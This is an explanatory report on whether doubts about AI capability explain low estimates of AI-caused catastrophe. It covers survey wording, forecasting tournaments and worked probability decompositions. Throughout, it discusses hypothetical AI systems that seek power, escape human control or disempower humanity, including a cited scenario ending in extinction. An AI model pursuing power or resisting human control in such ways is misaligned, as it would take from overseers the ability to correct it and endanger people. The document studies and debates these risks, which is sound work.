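# How beliefs about AI capability relate to estimates of catastrophic risk in surveys and forecasting tournaments

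## Capability beliefs, timelines and catastrophe probabilities

People who study artificial intelligence disagree widely about whether it could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, illustrates the range with two well-known researchers: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. People commonly attribute low estimates to doubt about the technology, since someone who thinks that AI will stay limited, or will need another century to mature, seems to have little reason to fear it. According to the same survey, earlier surveys had not examined the beliefs behind skepticism about AI safety, so people have often assumed, without checking, that doubt about AI's abilities leads to lower estimates of catastrophe.

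A capability belief is what a person thinks AI can do now, will ever be able to do, or will be able to do by a given date. A risk estimate is the probability a person assigns to an AI-caused catastrophe by a stated date.

Risk estimates look more precise than they are. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with a six-sided die. You know that at least one face has a star, and you think as many as four might. You could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, or 4/6 if asked whether one could. Most of the uncertainty about AI comes from this kind of ignorance, so two people who know the same things can give quite different estimates.

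### Four kinds of doubt about AI

Arguments about AI risk often conflate four beliefs. The first is about what present systems can do, which a person may think is less than their makers claim. The second is about whether machines will ever match or exceed people across most cognitive work, a level usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The third is about when AGI will arrive, since people who agree that it will come may expect it in 2035 or in 2090. Forecasters call this date a timeline, usually meaning the year by which someone puts the probability of a stated capability at 50%. The fourth is about how much power AGI will have over events. A person can expect AGI soon and still think that factories, laws and human institutions will limit its power for a long time.

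A person can hold any one of these doubts without the others. For example, someone may find today's chatbots unimpressive but expect a different method to produce AGI by 2040.

Timelines depend heavily on what the question specifies. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The instructions added "Think feasibility, not adoption", so it was enough that someone could build such machines. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents were given the same instruction but asked about the full automation of all occupations, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues do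 not know what explains the gap of almost seventy years. They suggest, among other possibilities, that people asked about occupations may have thought of adoption despite the instruction.

Questions about AI's power need different wording from questions about its capabilities. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters in 2023 for the year in which they would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The more skeptical participants expected AI to surpass people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, but they put this displacement centuries later. Asking them only about AGI would have missed the doubt that distinguished them from the other participants.

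Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, similarly distinguish between technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. Language models drafted most of the text of this RAND review, and researchers checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to people forecasting different targets. They add that colleagues with similar training still reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk when they use the same definitions and data.

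### What counts as a catastrophe

The outcome needs to be defined as carefully as the capability. Extinction is the narrowest outcome. Existential catastrophe also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers and, in some surveys, a permanent loss of human control. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, used a lower threshold. The top level of its five-point severity scale, also called "catastrophic", began at about a million deaths. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about two outcomes with numerical thresholds, according to a post by Hadshar and the tournament's organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute.

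| Source | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | "Extinction": fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Hadshar | "Catastrophe": more than 10% of humans die within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | "Existential catastrophe": extinction, or world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below 1 million, for at least a million years | By 2100 |
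| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | No date, or within 100 years |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | "Catastrophic": more than about 1 million deaths, or comparable harm of another kind | Late 2025 to late 2030 |

These definitions can classify the same future differently. Suppose AI systems take permanent control of the world while several billion people live on and the economy grows. Grace and colleagues' wording would cover that outcome if the loss of power was severe enough, but Rosenberg and colleagues' definition would not, because neither population nor output has collapsed. A person whose main fear is loss of control would therefore have to give a lower probability under Rosenberg and colleagues' definition than under Grace and colleagues' wording.

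Estimates also depend on how severe an outcome has to be to count as catastrophic. The experts in the 2026 study gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, which would be extremely high if "catastrophic" meant extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the same people about outcomes of different severity. Their skeptical participants gave a median of about 0.1% for existential catastrophe by 2100 and 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before then. The concerned participants' medians were 20 to 25% and 32%, respectively. The milder outcome raised the skeptics' figure roughly tenfold and the concerned figure by about half at most, but the two groups' estimates for it still differed about thirtyfold.

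### How a cut-off date brings timelines in

Most risk questions cover only the period up to a set date, often 2100, which is enough to make risk estimates depend on timelines. Suppose two hypothetical forecasters are certain that AGI will arrive eventually, and both see a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe soon after arrival. If one gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2100 and the other gives it 50%, their estimates of the risk by 2100 are 19% and 10%. Both would estimate 20% if there were no cut-off, but half of the second forecaster's risk falls after 2100.

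Published estimates depend on timelines in the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10% this century. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calls that figure reasonable, assuming a high probability that AI far beyond human ability will be created in that time.

A distant deadline lowers risk estimates less than a near one. Grace and colleagues asked one random group of researchers about extinction or severe disempowerment with no time limit, and another about the same outcome within the next 100 years. The mean answers were 16.2% and 14.4%, and the median was 5% in both groups. This small difference is about what one would expect, since the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. A 2050 deadline should reduce the estimate of a forecaster with late timelines by a much larger share.

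### Splitting a risk estimate in two

Let "capable AI" mean that AI of some stated level exists by the end date. Any risk estimate for that date then divides as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{catastrophe}) ={}& P(\text{capable AI}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{capable AI}) \\
&+ P(\text{no capable AI}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{no capable AI})
\end{aligned}
$$

The conditional forecast P(catastrophe | capable AI) is the probability of catastrophe given that capable AI has arrived. The vertical bar means "given that".

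Suppose, as an invented example, that there is no risk without capable AI, so the formula's second line is zero. Anna gives capable AI a 90% chance of arriving, and catastrophe a 20% chance if it does. Her risk estimate is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Ben agrees with her about the danger but gives capable AI only a 30% chance, so his estimate is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. The threefold difference in their capability beliefs produces a threefold difference in risk, which is the most it can produce. If both also assume a 5% chance of catastrophe from weaker AI where capable AI never arrives, their totals become 18.5% and 9.5%, and the ratio drops below two.

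Suppose that Carl's risk estimate is 0.18%, a hundredth of Anna's. For doubt about capability to explain the whole difference, Carl would have to share Anna's conditional estimate of 20% and give capable AI a 0.9% chance. Even a 5% chance would put his risk estimate at 1%. If Carl gives capable AI a 30% chance, as Ben does, his conditional estimate must be 0.6%, since 0.3 × 0.006 is 0.18%. If he then came to think capable AI was 90% likely and kept the same conditional estimate, his risk estimate would triple to 0.54%, and Anna's would still be about 33 times as high.

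Comparing such estimates as ratios is safer than subtracting them. If Carl adopts Anna's capability belief, the difference between their estimates shrinks from 17.82 percentage points to 17.46, so capability beliefs seem to explain almost none of it. If Anna adopts Carl's belief instead, her estimate falls to 6% and the difference shrinks to 5.82 points, so capability beliefs seem to explain most of it. The ratio between their estimates falls from 100 to 33 in both cases.

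The formula does not show why a person holds either belief, and the conditional term can include some doubts about capability. If Carl is asked to assume AI that outperforms people at most cognitive work, he may picture a brilliant adviser with no robots, money or authority. His 0.6% would then reflect a belief about how much power the system will have, as well as beliefs about its goals or about human defenses. Doubts about whether or when capable AI will exist therefore cannot explain a low conditional estimate, but doubts about its power can, unless the assumption grants the AI that power. Versions of the argument with more steps separate doubts about power from the other beliefs.

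### Surveys, tournaments and adversarial collaborations

The evidence comes from three kinds of study. In a survey, many people answer fixed questions alone, usually once. Grace and colleagues received responses from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those they contacted. No other method covers so many people, but respondents have little time to think and nobody challenges their answers.

Estimates vary greatly with who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard almost the same question that Grace and colleagues had asked researchers. The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and answered more than two years after the researchers, so the comparison is weak evidence of what either population would think under equal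 conditions.

Wording can matter even more. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from Karger (2023), *Forecasting existential risks*, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Their estimates were much lower when they saw example odds of rare events. Much of a hundredfold gap between two surveys may therefore come from the format of the question.

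In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities over weeks or months, explain them, read one another's reasons and revise. Organizers reward accuracy where they can measure it. The 2022 tournament also paid participants for persuading others. It ran from June to October with 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate on short-range questions in past tournaments. It is unknown how far superforecasters' skill carries over to questions about the year 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most research on such forecasting covers geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

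An adversarial collaboration brings opponents together to find out why they disagree. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one over eight weeks in April and May 2023, with eleven "skeptics" who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and eleven "concerned" participants whom the organizers expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Because the organizers chose people for their disagreement, the size of the gap does not show how common either view is. The exercise is useful for the reasons it draws out, but it should not be expected to produce full agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone had changed their mind, and about 34% reported some change,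 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

Participants in the 2023 project spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be expected to change a person's risk estimate or narrow the gap between two people's estimates. Alarming events that almost nobody thinks will happen therefore don't count. In a numerical example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a person puts the risk at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of occurring by 2030. Their risk estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event occurred and rise to 29.7% if it did not. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average 25%, as they must if the person's beliefs are consistent.

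A proxy is a belief that correlates with a risk estimate because the two share a cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. A general tendency to expect disaster could produce this pattern, whereas a view about pathogens is unlikely to produce a view about AI. Short timelines might accompany high risk estimates for a similar reason. If so, convincing a doubter that AGI is near would change their risk estimate little.

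## Four explanations of how capability doubts relate to low risk estimates

Doubt about AI's abilities might lower a person's risk estimate directly. It might have little to do with the estimate, or the two might share a cause. The estimates might also be too noisy to reveal any relation. More than one of these explanations can be true, whether for different people or for the same person. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who doubt the case for AI catastrophe, have made arguments for all four.

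### Capability doubts lower the estimate directly

An AI system can kill or permanently disempower humanity only if it can outwit or overpower the people who try to stop it. On this view, present systems are too weak to do that, so the danger depends on whether much stronger ones arrive before the cut-off date. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype, or that AGI is a century away, should therefore give a low risk estimate.

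Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, met many participants who seemed to reason this way. In an account quoted in Scott Alexander's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), he wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was "the same kind of hype that led to prior disappointments with AI". One thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causal reasoning, and the forecaster came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the forecaster had other similar objections that he never got round to raising.

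McCluskey found the suspicion of hype easy to understand. Someone who follows AI through news headlines sees 75 years of exaggeration, with real AI always about 30 years away. He had the impression that the most general AI systems had gone from superseding under 1% of human cognition a decade earlier to superseding around 10% in 2022, but he could not support this with solid evidence.

The participants still disagreed about whether AI would have a big impact this century, and he guessed that "something like half" of that disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would be. His account is limited evidence about the gap in extinction estimates, because it is one partisan's guess about disagreement over AI's impact, and he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants.

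Some skeptics accept the same reasoning. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They write that if they agreed with this forecast, they would favor making the safe transition to AGI a global priority. They accept the 96% under the question's definition of parity, but that definition is based on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they think exam results are weak evidence of what AI can do in the world. So they don't think the forecast shows that AGI is coming, though they would change their priorities if it were.

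People who expect AGI can still doubt that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will follow, because they may think progress will stop near the human level. The tournament did not ask about superintelligence. Alexander points out that most participants already expected AGI by 2100, so he places the main disagreement after its arrival. Judging by eye, he put them at about 80–20 in favor of AGI by 2100, and he guessed they would split about 50–50 on whether superintelligence would follow, which gives a 40% chance of superintelligence. He thought this was enough to explain why they gave a lower chance of an AI catastrophe than Metaculus users did, without their being any more optimistic about alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend). It was not enough to explain their low estimates of extinction.

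If people disagree about risk mainly because they disagree about AI capability, those who expect capable AI later should give lower risk estimates, especially for near deadlines. Two groups whose risk estimates differ thirtyfold should also differ roughly thirtyfold in the probability they give to sufficiently capable AI. Their risk estimates should be similar when both assume that such AI exists. People who change their minds about capability should also change their risk estimates.

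FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks when named forecasters expect AI to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several moved them later over the rest of 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. If this explanation is right, their risk estimates should have risen, fallen and then risen again. These changes could be very small, though, for estimates of risk by 2100.

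### The disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives

A person can expect AI to transform the world and still think catastrophe is unlikely. The best-known statement of this position is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, rather than something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

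They argue that a better AI method changes little until someone builds it into a product, people adopt the product, and organizations rearrange their work around it. Narayanan illustrates these stages with software in slides for a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, individuals who use it to make simple apps are the early adopters, and extreme personalization of software would be the eventual adaptation. Each stage has its own speed limit, according to the essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A sudden jump in what models can do would therefore not cause an equally sudden jump in their effects on the world, and Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades.

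Slow spread gives people time to notice and correct failures. Narayanan and Kapoor add that keeping control of AI requires no technical breakthrough, so ordinary safeguards and institutions can provide much of that control. If they are right, an AI system would have to gain dangerous power while many people and organizations had the time and means to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview without defending it against every objection, and they attach no probabilities to it.

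Critics have disputed several of these steps. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not show AI will keep behaving like past technologies. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes six theses, including the claim that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". If that is a fair summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, their confidence in human control depends partly on a doubt about capability. They can expect ordinary safeguards to hold because they do not expect anyone to need them against a system far more capable than people. Their position is therefore better evidence that they doubt AI's eventual power than that they are optimistic about controlling a superintelligence.

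Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is a cleaner example. He expects very powerful AI soon, so his optimism cannot come from thinking that AI will stay weak. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that he was "extremely optimistic" about what it would do for human progress. He wanted to give everyone a superintelligent assistant to use for their own aims, and he contrasted this with a future in which a central authority directs AI to automate all valuable work. He acknowledged new safety concerns, but he gave no probability of catastrophe. He also mostly assumed that people will be able to direct such systems, and he has a commercial interest in that being true.

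In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave the technical argument that Zuckerberg left out. People influence one another without being able to read or edit each other's brains, whereas developers can inspect and alter every number inside an AI system, and training adjusts those numbers directly toward the behavior that developers reward. Belrose and Pope concluded that AI should be easier to control than people are, and they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. Their argument does not depend on advanced AI being far off. Its weakness is that developers can read every number without understanding what the numbers do together.

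If this explanation is right, groups with very different risk estimates should largely agree about when AI will match people at cognitive work. Most of the ratio between their estimates should remain when both groups are asked to assume AGI. They should disagree about whether AI systems will seek power, how fast companies will give those systems control, and whether people will respond in time.

The result also depends on how powerful the AI is assumed to be. A reader persuaded by *AI as Normal Technology* could assume AI that outperforms every human expert and still give a low risk estimate, but might give a much higher one if told to assume AI that could defeat all human attempts to stop it.

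### Both beliefs have a common source

A belief about AI capability could also be a proxy for a wider outlook. In a plausible example from McCluskey's account, some skeptics remembered that the internet had affected economic growth less than its enthusiasts predicted, and so distrusted whoever predicted the biggest effects from a new technology. This distrust lowers forecasts of both AI progress and AI catastrophe, so a person can hold both forecasts without having derived the second from the first. Seeing a more impressive AI system might raise their forecast of progress but not of catastrophe, because human extinction would still be the most extreme prediction on offer.

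People also differ in how much they trust theoretical arguments. Nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction, so the case for expecting one consists of reasoning about systems that do not yet exist. The case for expecting AGI by a given date has more data behind it, but it also depends on extrapolation. Someone who distrusts long chains of reasoning will discount both.

Alexander's reaction to the tournament shows how much deference can change an estimate. Before he saw the results, he put the chance of extinction from AI at about 33%, while the tournament's figures ranged from 0.3% to 5%. He still found the arguments for danger convincing, but he wished that people who reject expert opinion on vaccines or the moon landing would defer more, so he felt some pressure to defer himself. He lowered his estimate to 20–25%, although he had learned only what other people believed and nothing new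 about AI's abilities. Someone more inclined to defer would have lowered their estimate much further.

A person's professional circle could have a similar effect. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2024 essay that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Within the AI safety community, they write, a high estimate of doom has become a way to signal identity and commitment. They also suspect that worry about existential risk draws people into forecasting. They offer these as reasons to think that published estimates are too high, but they don't measure the effect. Social pressure should also work in the other direction, since a researcher whose colleagues laugh at talk of superintelligence has a reason to give late timelines and low risk estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor say that there are reasons for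 underestimation but find them less persuasive, and they set them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI.

The last explanation is familiarity with the arguments. Alexander thought that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI extinction before the tournament, and that a few months of discussion alongside many other questions was too short to absorb it. A participant who commented on Astral Codex Ten agreed that the format kept people from exploring particular disagreements in depth. But in that person's experience, most of the concerned participants understood machine learning only superficially and had not engaged with serious critics such as Pope. Both could be right about the people they met, but a survey can test this explanation only if it measures what respondents know about the arguments separately from whether they agree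 with them.

If this explanation is right, people who doubt AI's capabilities should give lower risk estimates in a large, mixed population, but the relation should weaken when researchers compare people with the same profession, outlook and knowledge of the arguments. Capability doubts should also go with low estimates of risks unrelated to AI. Asking respondents to assume that powerful AI arrives should change their risk estimates only a little, and people who come to expect it sooner after an impressive product launch should keep roughly the same estimates. These last two results would also fit a disagreement about what happens after powerful AI arrives. But that disagreement gives no reason to expect capability doubts and low risk estimates to go together, so researchers can distinguish the two explanations by checking whether they do.

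### The numbers are too unreliable to show a relation

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the estimates themselves. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic. One is to count how often similar events happened in the past, as insurers do with car accidents. This needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to learn from. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI catastrophe, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of them helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the writer titotal similarly argues that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe today's systems and not the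 ones people worry about.

Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. There is no physical law of that kind for AI, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment, and their estimates vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction estimates at least 100 times as high as those of the lowest quarter of superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found very little quantitative modeling.

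Good track records would not settle whom to believe, because rare events hardly affect a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% for a one-in-a-million event and overstates it ten thousandfold. Let $\varepsilon$ be her floor of 0.01, and let the true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the events fall below the floor, and her average loss on those is also tiny. With logarithmic scoring, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, her disadvantage over all events is of the order of $\varepsilon^2$, while the luck in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of events $N$. Her error becomes visible when

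$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{N}} \ll \varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{so } N \text{ is of the order of } \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 10^8 .
$$

That is about a hundred million forecasts. With the Brier score, which squares the distance between forecast and outcome, it takes about a trillion.

These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and under the same assumptions they would need roughly 100,000 questions with either score, which is still far too many to be practical. The 2022 tournament asked 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and only 38 of them had known outcomes when the institute first checked the results. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the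 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the subject experts were about equally accurate overall on those 38. The scores so far therefore give little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute before moving to Metaculus, replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), defending the use of numerical estimates. She points out that people make claims about the future anyway, and that phrases like "very unlikely" mean different things to different readers. She also gives an example of numbers being useful without a clean reference class. The combined Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by February 11, 2022. Newspapers were still publishing confident denials that week, and the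 invasion began on February 24. The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks unusual events are impossible to forecast, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasting works for geopolitics and doubt that the skill carries over to extinction.

Hickman's other example supports her case better, though partly unintentionally. She imagines a person who puts AI existential risk at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the person's risk estimate would rise to one in a thousand. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterward is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's total estimate. If the person had said "negligible" and "quite worried" instead of giving numbers, nobody could have spotted the inconsistency.

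Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute makes a more modest claim for the estimates in *#200* (2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast by Rodriguez and Harris. He says that a published set of probabilities gives people something to disagree with, and that disagreements on such a complicated subject are much harder to discuss without one.

Karger's defense matters here because a number can be useless as a forecast and still reflect what someone sincerely believes. Narayanan and Kapoor say the tournament's medians mostly reflect how much different samples of people "fret about AI". If so, the medians could still show whether people who doubt AI's capabilities fret less. Ruling that out requires assuming that people have no stable belief to report, or that they translate the same belief into very different numbers. There is some support for this assumption. Lina Khan, then chair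 of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

Unstable answers make a relation look weaker than it is. Let $R$ be the reliability of a question, the correlation one would get between two sets of answers if the same people answered it twice. Then, if the errors in the answers are independent,

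$$
r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{capability}} \times R_{\text{risk}}} .
$$

If the true correlation is 0.6, and the reliabilities are 0.5 for the capability question and 0.3 for the risk question, a survey would find a correlation of only about 0.23. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that capability is not the crux unless the researchers know how stable the answers are. Random noise tends to average out across a group, though, so it cannot explain a large, repeated difference between two groups. That difference must come from something the groups do not share, which may be only a habit of using small numbers.

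If unreliability is the main explanation, the same people should give very different answers when researchers ask them twice or change the wording, and the relation between capability beliefs and risk estimates should be inconsistent across studies. If the answers are stable and the relation keeps its direction across formats, this explanation fails as an account of what people believe. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to policymakers could still be sound, since people can be consistently wrong.

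### One person for each combination of beliefs

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, fits the expected pattern. In 2026 he moved his forecast for very capable AI earlier, and *AI 2027* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, has an ending in which AI wipes out humanity. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, fits less neatly. He argued in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that language models will not become superintelligent, but he expects a different, more brain-like method to get there. He thinks that without a future technical breakthrough, the resulting AI would not care whether people live or die.

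| | Sees a high risk | Sees a low risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects very capable AI soon** | Daniel Kokotajlo: moved his date earlier in 2026, as FutureSearch reports; published a scenario with an extinction ending in 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg: called superintelligence "now in sight" in July 2025 and was "extremely optimistic" |
| **Doubts present AI, or expects slow change** | Steven Byrnes: argued in 2025 that language models will fall short, but that a later method will probably be disastrous | Arvind Narayanan: argued with Kapoor in 2025 that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control |

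The placements are rough because none of these statements includes a probability of catastrophe, so "high" and "low" are interpretations of what each person argued. Byrnes fits least well, because he doubts today's leading method but does not claim that superintelligence is a century away.

Zuckerberg is a counterexample to the claim that everyone who expects powerful AI soon must think it very dangerous, and Byrnes to the claim that nobody unimpressed by language models could be worried. Neither contradicts the argument that catastrophe requires very capable AI. Zuckerberg expects the capability but not the danger. This is consistent with the argument, which holds that capability is necessary for catastrophe, not that it is sufficient. Byrnes expects very capable AI to come from something other than language models. A counterexample to the argument would be someone who thinks AI will never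 be very capable but still gives a high chance that it destroys humanity.

Four names are also too few to show how common each combination is. Imagine 1,000 people, half of whom expect very capable AI soon. If 80% of those who expect it see a high risk, compared with 20% of the doubters, capability belief is a strong guide to risk estimates. Yet 200 people would still either expect very capable AI soon and see a low risk, or doubt it and see a high one. If instead half of each group sees a high risk, knowing someone's capability belief doesn't help predict their risk estimate. The same four people could appear in the table in either case, so telling the two populations apart requires asking many people both questions.

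## Whether AI researchers who expect weaker or later AI give lower risk estimates

AI Impacts, which runs Grace and colleagues' surveys, asked AI researchers about both timelines and risk in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. If the direct explanation is right, researchers with later timelines should give lower risk estimates, and risk estimates should rise as timelines shorten. The published results bear on both predictions but are more informative about the second.

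### How AI Impacts asked about timing and risk

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI research venues in the previous year. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's views on risk would not affect whether they took part. They offered participants $50 because a pilot had shown that payment increased responses.

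To keep the survey short, software gave each of the 2,778 respondents a random selection of the questions. The combined forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from 1,714 of these respondents, and the combined forecast of 2116 for the automation of all occupations comes from 774.

A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave a probability for each of a set of future years, and the other half gave a year for each of a set of probabilities. The first format gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years and the second gave the same chance within 17 years, so a researcher's recorded timeline depends partly on which format the survey software assigned. Grace and colleagues do not know which is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The later journal version of the paper adds a third method. Respondents estimated how far their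 own research area had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it, and extrapolating from those answers gave a median of 19 years.

Risk estimates have the same problem. The median was 5% both for the general question about AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment and for the version limited to 100 years. A third random group gave a median of 10% when asked about the same outcome as a result of human inability to control advanced AI. That cannot be more probable than the outcome in the general question, because it is only one of the ways AI advances could cause it.

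Grace and colleagues also asked people to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, which removed doubt about HLMI's arrival from the estimate. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, the same as for the general question, which assumes nothing about HLMI. If most respondents had given low answers to the general question because they doubted that HLMI would ever come, their answers should have been higher when they had to assume it.

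The mean answer was 9% when the question assumed HLMI and 16.2% when it didn't, even though assuming HLMI can't make a catastrophe that requires it less likely. The most likely cause is the question format, since people who must divide 100% among several outcomes have less left for the worst one than people who give a single number. The equal medians rule out a large effect of doubt about HLMI on the typical answer, but wording effects of this size could easily hide a modest one.

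The typical respondent also expected AI to advance beyond the human level. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Suppose someone is sure HLMI will come, gives this 60% chance, and thinks only such vastly superior AI could cause a catastrophe. If their risk estimate is 5%, becoming certain that vastly superior AI will arrive would raise it to 0.05 / 0.6, or about 8%.

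Respondents expressed more doubt about what AI systems will try to do. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that at least some leading systems might have in 2043. About 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some of these systems would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. The only trait with a median answer below an even chance was "take actions to attain power."

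### Objections to the questions and to the sample

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey, partly because it assumed that someone will build HLMI. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Not every AI researcher takes HLMI as a given, and he argued that almost any answer to a question that assumes it could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. He objected that the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen or what the hypothetical AI could do.

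Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this.

Dietterich's objection does not affect the widely quoted 5%, because the three extinction questions do not assume HLMI. Where a question does assume HLMI, the assumption helps test the role of capability doubts, because people who doubt HLMI have to answer about the same world as everyone else. Van Erven's objection is more serious, because people can assume that HLMI exists and still doubt how much power it would have.

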